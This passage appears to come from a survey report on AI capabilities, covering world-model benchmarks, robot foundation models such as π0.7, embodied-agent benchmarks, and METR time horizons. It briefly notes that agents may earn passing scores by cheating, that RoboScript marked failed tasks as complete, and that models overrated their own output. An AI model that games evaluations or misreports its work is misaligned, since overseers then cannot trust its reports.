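*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed two of the assumptions, the first being that the agent is deterministic. An agent that chooses between the two alternatives by tossing a fair coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even if it knows nothing about the door, so the extension requires δ to be below 0.5.

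Random choices also make the estimate less precise. With δ = 0.2, a deterministic agent still has to switch at k = 7, because the worse alternative at k = 6 or 7 offers less than 80% of the better one's chance. A random agent could choose the worse alternative at k = 6 up to 70% of the time and still meet the requirement, so its preference might appear to change one step too early or too late.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The best agent should prefer betting on two failed pushes in a row (42%) to betting on one successful push (35%), and prefer betting on one successful push to betting on three failures in a row (27%). These two choices alone imply that the probability of a successful push is between 0.32 and 0.38.

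The other assumption, that the agent sees the whole state, isn't needed. The result holds even if the agent sees nothing useful. The goals have no time limit, so the agent can move at random until it has pushed the shut door often enough, and only its first choice requires any knowledge. The goals also refer to the true state of the door, so the agent can succeed without being able to tell that it has.

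Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might not hold under a time limit. It also does not hold in general if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. For example, when every state looks the same, an agent can perform optimally without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. Goals about observations may be more realistic for a robot with a camera.

### What the theorem does not cover

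The theorem shows that a policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that has a good model but plans badly would fail the competence requirement, so the method might miss its model. The requirement is also hard to check in a real environment such as a kitchen, which has far too many states and goals to test.

Richens and colleagues think the result removes a major reason for training agents without an explicit model, since such agents can't avoid learning one. But it also means that if this training produces a general agent, the agent will have learned a model that its developers didn't have to build. The theorem doesn't show which approach is easier.

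The theorem also covers only new goals in an unchanging environment. Richens and colleagues combine it with an earlier result to show that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge, including what causes what. Robustness to such changes can therefore require more than the world model the theorem guarantees.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

Vafa and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a system can do well on a narrower task without behaving as if it had a coherent model. They trained language models from scratch on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that one dataset contained 91 million random routes and describes the models' accuracy at predicting the next turn as near-perfect.

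Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map implied by the generated routes. Their program matched each route to real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary street only when nothing else could explain a turn. The resulting map had streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other roads.

To test whether random errors could have produced such a map, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were evidently not random.

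This doesn't contradict the theorem. In a street map, each turn either leads to a given street or doesn't, so P is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. An agent that met the theorem's conditions would therefore have to encode the map exactly. A model that invents streets must fail badly at some of the goals the theorem requires, however well it continues ordinary taxi routes.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) revisits the experiment and concludes instead that the network accurately represents the intersections and the streets between them. It reports that interventions inside the network confirm that the network uses this map to navigate. The impossible routes apparently come from errors in how the network locates itself on the map or chooses where to go next. A map reconstructed from behaviour can't distinguish these errors from a bad internal map.

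The training task also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trained a model to predict its own next internal state, and the map reconstructed from its routes was more consistent with the real one. The true map has only 4,580 intersections, so a good model of it can be compact.

### Exploring first and answering questions later

Another way to test for a world model is to let a system explore an environment and then ask questions that its exploration didn't directly answer. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call this procedure WorldTest in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies it to 43 small grid worlds, including Atari-like games, a simulation of plant growth and the strategy game Nim. In 17 of the worlds, the same action can have different results.

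The player first explores without a goal or a score and can reset the world at any time. One of three tests follows. The table shows the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model they tested, and of a program that acts at random:

| Test | What the player does | Claude Opus 4.6 | Random program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Chooses which of six options fits the hidden part of the last frame | 44.2% | 16.7% |
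| Change detection | Finds the moment when one rule of the world changes | 19.8% | – |
| Planning | Brings part of the grid into a target arrangement | 55.8% | 39.9% |

The random program had up to 1,000 steps to reach each planning goal, so its result isn't directly comparable with Opus's. But it shows that many of the goals require little understanding, which makes the planning score less impressive than it looks.

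Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and tested five models. The human baseline was 90.2% overall, while the best of the five models, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. People outperformed all five in every world and on every type of test. Opus 4.6 later raised the best model score to 39.9%.

The human baseline is the 80th-percentile score from 20 human attempts at each problem, used instead of the average because some participants made little effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, the baseline can therefore be full marks even if only about a quarter of the attempts succeeded. The models had one attempt per problem. Humans probably did outperform the models, but the average participant's lead may have been much smaller.

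People and models also explored differently. Resets and deliberate waiting made up about a quarter of people's distinct actions but less than 7% of any model's. After a reset, people often repeated much the same actions, like a scientist repeating an experiment. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also tended to keep using their original rules when later observations contradicted them. A low score can therefore come from poor experiments or a failure to revise beliefs, as well as from poor prediction.

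Opus 4.6 is older than the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3, such as Astra, which wrote down the games' rules as it played. The newest models may well do much better on AutumnBench too.

### Can a language model keep a world running?

In most tests, a program runs the environment and a model acts in it. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has eight language models run the environment. In one part of the benchmark, a model reads a story in instalments and uses software tools to update a record of the world. For example, a courier might carry a card to a guard, who uses it to open a gate. A record that ends with the gate open can still be wrong if the model never recorded the courier handing over the card.

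Chen and colleagues therefore scored events separately from the relations between them, such as cause and order. On the nine stories that every model attempted, the models completed 69% to 81% of the required events and other items but satisfied only 51% to 74% of the relations. The average score for causal relations fell from 68% when the world's objects and abilities were already in place to 36% when the model started with only a map. A language model judged some of the events, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

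In the other part, a program runs the world by fixed rules and the model predicts what will change. The score is

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (changes predicted + changes that happened)

If ten things change and a model predicts six changes, four of them correctly, its F1 is 8/16, or 0.5. A prediction counts as correct only if it names both the thing that changes and its new value. The table shows how the scores changed over the course of a run:

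| Information given to the model | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Full rules, no feedback | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Brief descriptions, no feedback | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Brief descriptions, feedback after each step | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Feedback kept the scores fairly stable because the models no longer had to build on their own mistakes. But no model scored above 0.23 when predicting the world 48 time units ahead.

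Chen and colleagues conclude from the gap between the first two rows that the models depend on written rules and haven't really mastered the dynamics. That conclusion seems too strong, because the brief descriptions leave out details the models would need to calculate exact values. The models were much better at identifying which rules would apply than at giving the resulting values. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of the gap anyone could have closed.

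Two models also showed a double dissociation within world modelling. With feedback, GLM 5.3 Flash predicted the next stretch of events better than Qwen-3.8 Flash (0.49 against 0.41). Qwen was better at predicting what would have happened after a different action (0.42 against 0.32). These figures come from only six simulated worlds, so they are only modest evidence that the two abilities are separate.

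*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were not among the eight models, on the related problem of building a working 3D world in code. Without an agent harness, both scored far above the other models. But models without a harness generally got the starting state right more reliably than the behaviour that followed or the final state.

### Why accurate predictions may not help an agent

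A system can score high on next-step prediction without understanding its environment, because most of the environment usually stays the same from one step to the next. If one cell changes in a 16 by 16 grid, a program that copies the previous frame gets 255 of 256 cells right, or 99.6%, but misses the only change that matters to a player. Similarly, a model trained on taxi routes can often predict a plausible next turn without knowing exactly which streets connect.

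Even a coherent world model is useful only if the agent can identify its current state in it and search it well. On AutumnBench, an agent with access to the worlds' true rules still scored below the human baseline on all three tests. Better predictions may also make little difference when an agent would have chosen well without them. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), predictions from a learned world model improved results on simulated science tasks but not on household tasks, where they changed only 9% of one agent's actions.

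### Generated video worlds

Genie 3 is a video generator that also serves as a simulator, because an agent can act in the scenes it generates. Realistic images are weak evidence that such a model understands how a world works. The conference summary of *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* gives the example of a system that might generate an accurate video of a cook at work without being able to turn it into a recipe.

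A more demanding test is whether the world stays consistent when the player can't see it. In the courier example, a player might leave after the guard opens the gate and return much later to find the gate open but the card gone. Chen and colleagues cite the reports on Genie 2, the previous version, and on a similar model called Oasis as evidence that consistency can fade over long interactions. According to *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), most existing benchmarks would miss such failures because they emphasise image quality or short-term prediction. *World Reasoning Arena* instead tests whether an agent can use a world model to compare possible actions before taking one.

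SIMA 2's improvement after practising in Genie 3's city scenes shows that generated worlds can be useful for training. It is a weaker test of how long those worlds stay consistent, because an agent can learn to walk to a tree even if the tree changes once it is out of sight.

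## Embodiment: robots in unfamiliar homes and language models controlling robots

SIMA 2 only has to press keys, because the game moves its character's legs. Software that controls a robot has to move every joint itself, and an error of a centimetre can make the gripper miss an object. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning over far less time, so people find the older skills easy and don't notice how hard they are. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this pattern well, since it mastered unfamiliar games but completed few tasks with robot arms.

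### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It works in a loop:

1. The model receives up to four camera views, including one from each wrist, with a few seconds of earlier images. It also receives the positions of the robot's joints and a text such as "fold the shirt".
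2. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, which has already learned from images and text on the web, processes all of this.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the result to produce the next 50 commands. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five rounds until they form a plausible movement.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and a simple controller drives each motor towards its target. Most of the robots take 50 commands a second, so this lasts 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Then the model starts again with new images.

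The random start in the third step matters because there is often more than one good way to move. If people sometimes grasp a cup from the left and sometimes from the right, a network that learned the average would make the robot reach for the middle.

A VLA learns mostly by imitation. Training adjusts its parameters to maximise, at least approximately, the average of

log π(a | o, c)

where a is the recorded sequence of actions, o is what the robot had just observed, c is the instruction, and π is the probability that the model gives to those actions.

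This requires recordings of actions, which are scarce. People fill the web with text for their own reasons, but they don't record their joint positions when they do the laundry. A video of a person shows the movement but not the commands a robot would need to reproduce it. Companies therefore pay people to steer robots by remote control. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of the Robot Olympics, a set of household challenges, says that somebody usually has to demonstrate each task hundreds of times. In one set of household demonstrations, a task took 130 seconds on average, so an operator who recorded for eight hours without a break would produce about 220 demonstrations, while a program can copy millions of web pages in that time.

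Testing also takes a lot of work. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that, unlike language benchmarks, tests on real robots require resetting the scene after each attempt.

### What π0.7 learned from

Physical Intelligence dealt with the shortage partly by using data that developers often throw away. The training mix includes clumsy demonstrations, failures, and recordings of earlier models at work. It also includes demonstrations on many kinds of robot in laboratories and real homes, public robot datasets, videos people filmed from their own point of view, and ordinary web data.

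Imitating failures would normally make a robot worse. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake. During use, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. To test the labels, they trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their laundry data, with or without labels. Adding lower-quality data kept improving the models trained with labels but could worsen those trained without them.

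The variety of tasks in the robot data also mattered. Removing the 20% of the data with the most diverse tasks hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random 20%. Both reduced datasets were the same size, so this is good evidence that training on varied tasks transfers to new ones.

The prompt can also include a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A separate image model, which serves as a world model, generates a new picture at least every four seconds. These pictures were critical when Ai and colleagues asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because it had only seen people do the reverse.

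### Unfamiliar homes, an unfamiliar robot and an air fryer

The company ran all the tests of π0.7 itself, on real robots. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, the robot received 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items or cleaning up a spill. It followed a much larger share of the instructions than the two previous versions did. The score counts each instruction separately, so the robot gets credit even if it doesn't finish a whole chore.

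The shirt-folding test used a pair of heavy industrial UR5e arms. Physical Intelligence had recordings of smaller, lighter robots folding laundry, but none of these arms doing it. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. People controlling the smaller robots often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

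Ten expert operators then tried the same task. They had steered robots for 375 hours on average but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. This fairly compares how well π0.7 and the operators adapt to new arms on a first attempt. It doesn't mean that π0.7 folds shirts as well as people do, since people rarely fail with their own hands and the operators would probably have improved with practice.

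Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that did much better at loading a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person talked it through the steps, such as picking up the potato and opening the fryer. Given only the overall command, it made a few false starts, completed part of the task and never finished. The developers then used the spoken instructions to train a separate part of the system to produce the steps itself. The robot then did about as well without a coach as it had with one, and nobody had to record any new movements. So it already had most of the necessary motor skills but couldn't put them in order.

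As with SIMA 2's games, it is hard to tell how new the task was. After a long search, the developers found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be remixing familiar skills, but they consider this the essence of generalisation.

Reliability is the clearest limit. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot.

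### Which robots work outside the laboratory

Two months before π0.7 came out, Epoch AI published *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of what autonomous robots could do. Rivière and Denain (2026) put each task into one of five stages, from early research to production. They looked for the best robot of any shape and excluded robots that follow a fixed script or a remote operator.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Evidence from real robots |
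|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Reliability above 99%, according to roboticists |
| Delivering food | Pilot | Paying customers, but only in small areas |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the laboratory | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the laboratory | Works in some unfamiliar homes, often not on the first try |
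| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots have done parts of the job, but none has done all of it |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Robots have made a sandwich and an omelette, but no pasta or salad |

Moravec's paradox doesn't predict this order, because every row involves perception and movement. Rivière and Denain think the difference is how controlled or forgiving the environment is. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. A company can arrange a warehouse around its robots, whereas a home keeps changing. Even laundry is commercial under the right conditions. DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection, but towels are much more alike than the contents of a laundry basket. Self-driving cars are the main exception. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026)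 notes that they have reached mass deployment while other robots still struggle in unstructured places.

Most robots were three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain consider transfer the bottleneck rather than speed, since a robot can work for 20 hours a day or while its owner is out. Most demonstrations show a robot that its developers tuned for one task in one place, so a video of a robot using a key is little evidence that it could use other keys. π0.7 improves transfer, though its success rate on new tasks is still far below that of robots in warehouses.

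### General models at the controls

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that weren't built for robots can control them. It covered several models from Anthropic and other companies, mostly in simulation. On kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, the models used camera images to choose each movement of a simulated arm. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks and several completed none, though newer models more often reached and grasped the right object.

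These scores depended heavily on how the model was connected to the robot. One tool let the model move a marker over the camera image and read off which object was there and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, the tool raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Models also did far better when they supervised a ready-made robot policy.

The simulator paused while a model generated each command, which made the task easier than real-time control. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

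Berman and colleagues also ran informal tests in which models steered a real four-legged robot. No model managed one lap of an office corridor using the camera alone. The models missed turns or acted as if they had already turned. One drove the robot at its target's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped it. Another classed a bin as safely to the left and then walked the robot into it. Separate software handled the walking, so these were failures to work out where things were.

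### Newer models in the Embodied Agent Arena and RobotWorld

Two larger benchmarks from autumn 2026 tested newer models, again only in simulation. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Embodied Agent Arena, which combines tasks from many existing benchmarks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RobotWorld, whose 84 tasks also include driving, flying and keeping legged robots balanced.

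| Model | Arena: manipulation tasks completed, of 182 | RobotWorld: tasks completed, of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87 (47.8%) | 13 (15.5%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80 (44.0%) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76 (41.8%) | 16 (19.0%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38 (20.9%) | 1 (1.2%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 (18.7%) | 1 (1.2%) |

The best of the five models in RobotWorld left 68 tasks unfinished, including 63 that no model solved. Some of those tasks may be unreasonably hard. Yang and colleagues checked that the scoring worked but did not confirm that every task could be solved with the controls the models had. They also used Astra's records to set some of the interaction limits, which could have favoured Astra slightly.

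Both benchmarks gave each model one attempt per task, so small leads mean little. Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 Argon in the Arena, but falls behind if the 13 source benchmarks are weighted equally. Rankings also differ between tests. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Astra on RoboDojo, but a Fable model completed only 24.7% of the Arena's manipulation tasks, well below Astra.

Qwen-Max and Astra were almost level on the Arena's questions about spatial relations, at 68.9% and 69.4%, but Qwen-Max completed only 9.3% of the manipulation tasks. Being able to describe where things are is therefore not enough to move them. Better planning also did not always go with better manipulation. Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks, where the actions are mostly ready-made, and Opus 5.5 only 48.4%, yet Opus was slightly ahead at manipulation. This has the form of a double dissociation, in which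 each model is better at one of the two abilities, but Opus's lead at manipulation rests on 11 tasks and could be luck.

In one failed attempt, DeepSeek's model brought the gripper within 2.8 millimetres of its target position, but the ball it was supposed to carry had rolled away. Ten models each attempted ten sequences of five goals. Of these 100 attempts, 18 reached the fourth goal and nine reached the fifth. Code errors were not the main obstacle, because the models could fix them much more reliably than they could recover from a dropped block. The code failed at some point in 65 of the attempts, and the model later got it running in 62 of those, but only three of the 65 completed the sequence.

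### Household chores in a smart home

*PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated home with working appliances, which a robot can operate by pressing buttons or sending commands over a network. The researchers asked people what they would want a household robot to do and turned the answers into 40 tasks. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 (two versions older than π0.7) and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Each ran in three setups: alone, with a small language model as planner, and with a planner that could also send network commands. None of the six variants completed any of the 120 test episodes.

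This result is worse than the Arena's, but it is weak evidence about frontier models because neither the VLAs nor the planner was one. The two VLAs also learned the robot and its tasks from only 340 demonstrations, or 5.7 hours, which Pyo and colleagues think probably contributed to the failures.

The length of the tasks added to the difficulty, since demonstrations averaged 9.9 steps and any step could fail. On its own, π0.5 completed 38% of the steps that involved moving to the right place and 13% of those that involved picking something up.

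Pyo and colleagues then replaced one half of the system at a time with a perfect substitute. Given perfect plans and correct network commands, π0.5 got only 24% of the way through a task on average before its first failure. With a body that never failed, the best of five planners, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, got 57% of the way. Physical skill was the bigger obstacle for these systems, but even with perfect physical skill they would have failed some tasks.

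### Practising in a simulator and writing down the lesson

Language models do much better with good tools and a chance to practise. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system called RoboScript around a language model whose parameters never change. The model calls functions such as grasp and place, and a motion planner works out the joint movements. After each action, the model receives a report of where the arm ended up and whether the gripper is holding anything.

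For each task, the model studies one demonstration, practises in a simulator and revises a set of notes. The notes describe relations such as gripping a handle at its midpoint, and a program rejects any notes that contain fixed coordinates. The model then uses the finished notes on new layouts.

In simulation, RoboScript with GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 83.4% of attempts across 50 two-armed tasks. The best trained robot policy scored 61.7%, even though it had learned from 50 demonstrations of each task. On ordinary scenes the two were nearly equal, at 83.6% and 81.5%. RoboScript's advantage came from scenes with different textures, lighting, table heights and clutter, where the trained policy fell to 41.8%. Fang and colleagues left out policies trained on such scenes, and including them would probably have narrowed the gap.

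Practice raised the model's success rate. On a subset of ten tasks, the model succeeded 78.5% of the time with its full notes, 69% with notes written from the demonstration alone and 68% with only the instruction. The demonstration therefore helped little until the model had tried the task itself. The 68% also shows how much the functions and motion planner contribute. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which completed one task in RobotWorld, reached 78.1% with RoboScript. The tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that a model's robot score depends on its harness at least as much as a game score does.

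Fang and colleagues tested only four tasks on a real robot, with ten attempts at each. The notes came from practice with a different, simulated robot, and a small program adapted them to the new arms. The robot rang a bell in all ten attempts, lifted a roller with both arms in seven, moved a playing card in seven and stacked two bowls in six. These results are encouraging for skills learned without practice on a real robot, but the test was much narrower than the simulated one, and the robot followed a plan made in advance instead of replanning as it went.

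### Is embodiment part of intelligence?

Researchers disagree about what results like these mean. Yang and colleagues report that Malik doubts whether picking up and putting down objects shows competence in dexterity and dynamics, while Isola and Fu emphasise what agents can do with controllers and other robotics tools. This stems from an older disagreement about whether a system that is bad at physical tasks lacks some intelligence or only lacks good hardware and data.

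Robots may fail because of their hardware or a lack of data rather than a lack of intelligence, just as a person who loses the use of their hands doesn't become less intelligent. Even experts failed about one time in five when they first folded shirts with the UR5e, so some robot failures are due to the arms. More data also seems to help with tasks that people expected to require new hardware. The creator of the Robot Olympics told Scientific American that turning a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone after enough demonstrations. The robots were still far from reliable. Rivière and Denain report an average success rate of around 52% across the company's Robot Olympics tasks.

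Brooks, by contrast, argued in the early 1990s that intelligence has to grow out of perceiving and acting in the world, with abstract reasoning built on top. Several of the failures above support a modest version of this view. A better gripper would not have helped the models that got lost in an office corridor, or the planners in PAIR that failed even with a perfect body. RoboScript also wrongly marked a task as complete in more than a quarter of its failed attempts. Most people would say it takes intelligence to keep track of where one is and to notice whether an action worked.

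More data might also fix these failures, but a lack of data can explain almost any missing ability. Models can score poorly on logic puzzles before they have practised them, and few people conclude that logic is therefore separate from intelligence. RoboScript's results support both sides. The model learned little from a demonstration until it had acted and seen the consequences, as Brooks would expect, but a simulated body was enough.

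The disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means, which no experiment can settle. But comparisons with human operators can isolate the effect of the equipment. The shirt-folding test included such a comparison, while the Arena and RobotWorld scores only compare models with one another.

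## Autonomy: how long a system can work without help

RoboScript sometimes marked a failed robot task as complete, so its owner would have to check even the tasks it got right. Software agents have the same problem. They don't need a body, so researchers can test them on much longer tasks, including some that take a skilled person more than a day.

### Permission and ability

People often use "autonomy" for the freedom a system has rather than for what it can do alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels of this freedom by the role that remains for the user:

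| Level | User's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user makes the decisions and the agent carries out requests |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the planning and the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but needs consent for risky steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch and stop it |

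A developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, and the choice need not match the agent's ability. A weak agent at level 5 would make its mistakes unsupervised, while a strong one might stay at level 1 because its owner wants to make every decision.

A system can be given less freedom because it is more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company found early evidence on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and then restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power that its researchers allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads the company analysed.

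### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon measures ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
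2. An agent attempts each task six times, with a limit on time and tokens, and a program scores the result. Reviewers look for attempts that earned a passing score by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* identifies the curve as a logistic regression, which can take the form

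success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. METR also excludes long jobs that are easy to divide. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

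In the original study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported faster growth in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They used new, harder tasks because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the old ones.

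### What a 27-hour horizon means at higher reliability

Few employers would leave an agent alone with work that it gets wrong half the time. A simple assumption gives an estimate of how long a task can be at higher success rates. If failures strike at a constant rate, every hour of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, and

success = 0.5^(t/h)

Solving for t with h = 27 hours gives:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
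|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 23.5 minutes |

Even on this assumption, someone who needs 99% reliability could only hand over tasks of less than half an hour. Measured curves don't fit the assumption well, however, and are mostly less favourable at 80%:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant failure rate | 80% horizon, measured |
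|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

These are METR's original measurements, as reported in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, for GPT-5 and in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* for Opus. METR has since changed its tasks and corrected a mistake in its analysis, so its current figures may differ. Opus's 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

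If the curve for a model with a 27-hour horizon were as flat as the one for Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be about 2.5 hours instead of 8.7. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already reached about four hours at 80%. At 99%, the estimate depends far more on the choice of curve than on the data. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's curve gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

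The curves are flat because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. In a group of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With a constant failure rate, an agent would have a 50% chance of success on a task at its horizon, and six attempts would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's failures therefore depend largely on the task.

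The time a task takes a human is an especially poor guide to its difficulty when the task is short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So even if the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the underlying ability may not be improving steadily.

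### How uncertain the horizons are

The human times are uncertain too. METR leaves out failed human attempts, so a task that most people fail can be rated as short if one person solves it quickly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time is much more reliable, because it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the doubling time too.

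Long horizons are also hard to measure because few tasks are long enough. When a model solves nearly every task in the collection, it is hard to tell where its success rate falls to 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Adding long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars.

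### Real jobs at Epoch AI

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over parts of a real job to AI, and it failed at all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger test that Epoch AI then developed from this idea. The tasks are ones that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather the context it needs and use the right tools, and people grade the result by the standards they apply to human work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

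A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including these companies' newest. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models met the standard for contractors at analysing a data centre.

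A system can average 82% without producing any acceptable work, because in most jobs doing well on some parts doesn't make up for failing on others. A research report may have good charts, correct sums and clear prose, but if it misses the main finding, somebody has to redo it. In the research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings. They also reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a serious obstacle to working alone, since an agent that overrates its work won't revise it or ask for help when it should.

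The result doesn't contradict the 27-hour horizon. METR's horizon is the task length at which a model passes half of a set of software tasks, while Hong asked whether a model's work was good enough to replace an employee's. Epoch AI's jobs also come from a single organisation, and a model could do better in an office with more routine work.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that it consists of 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth an average of $600 each. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

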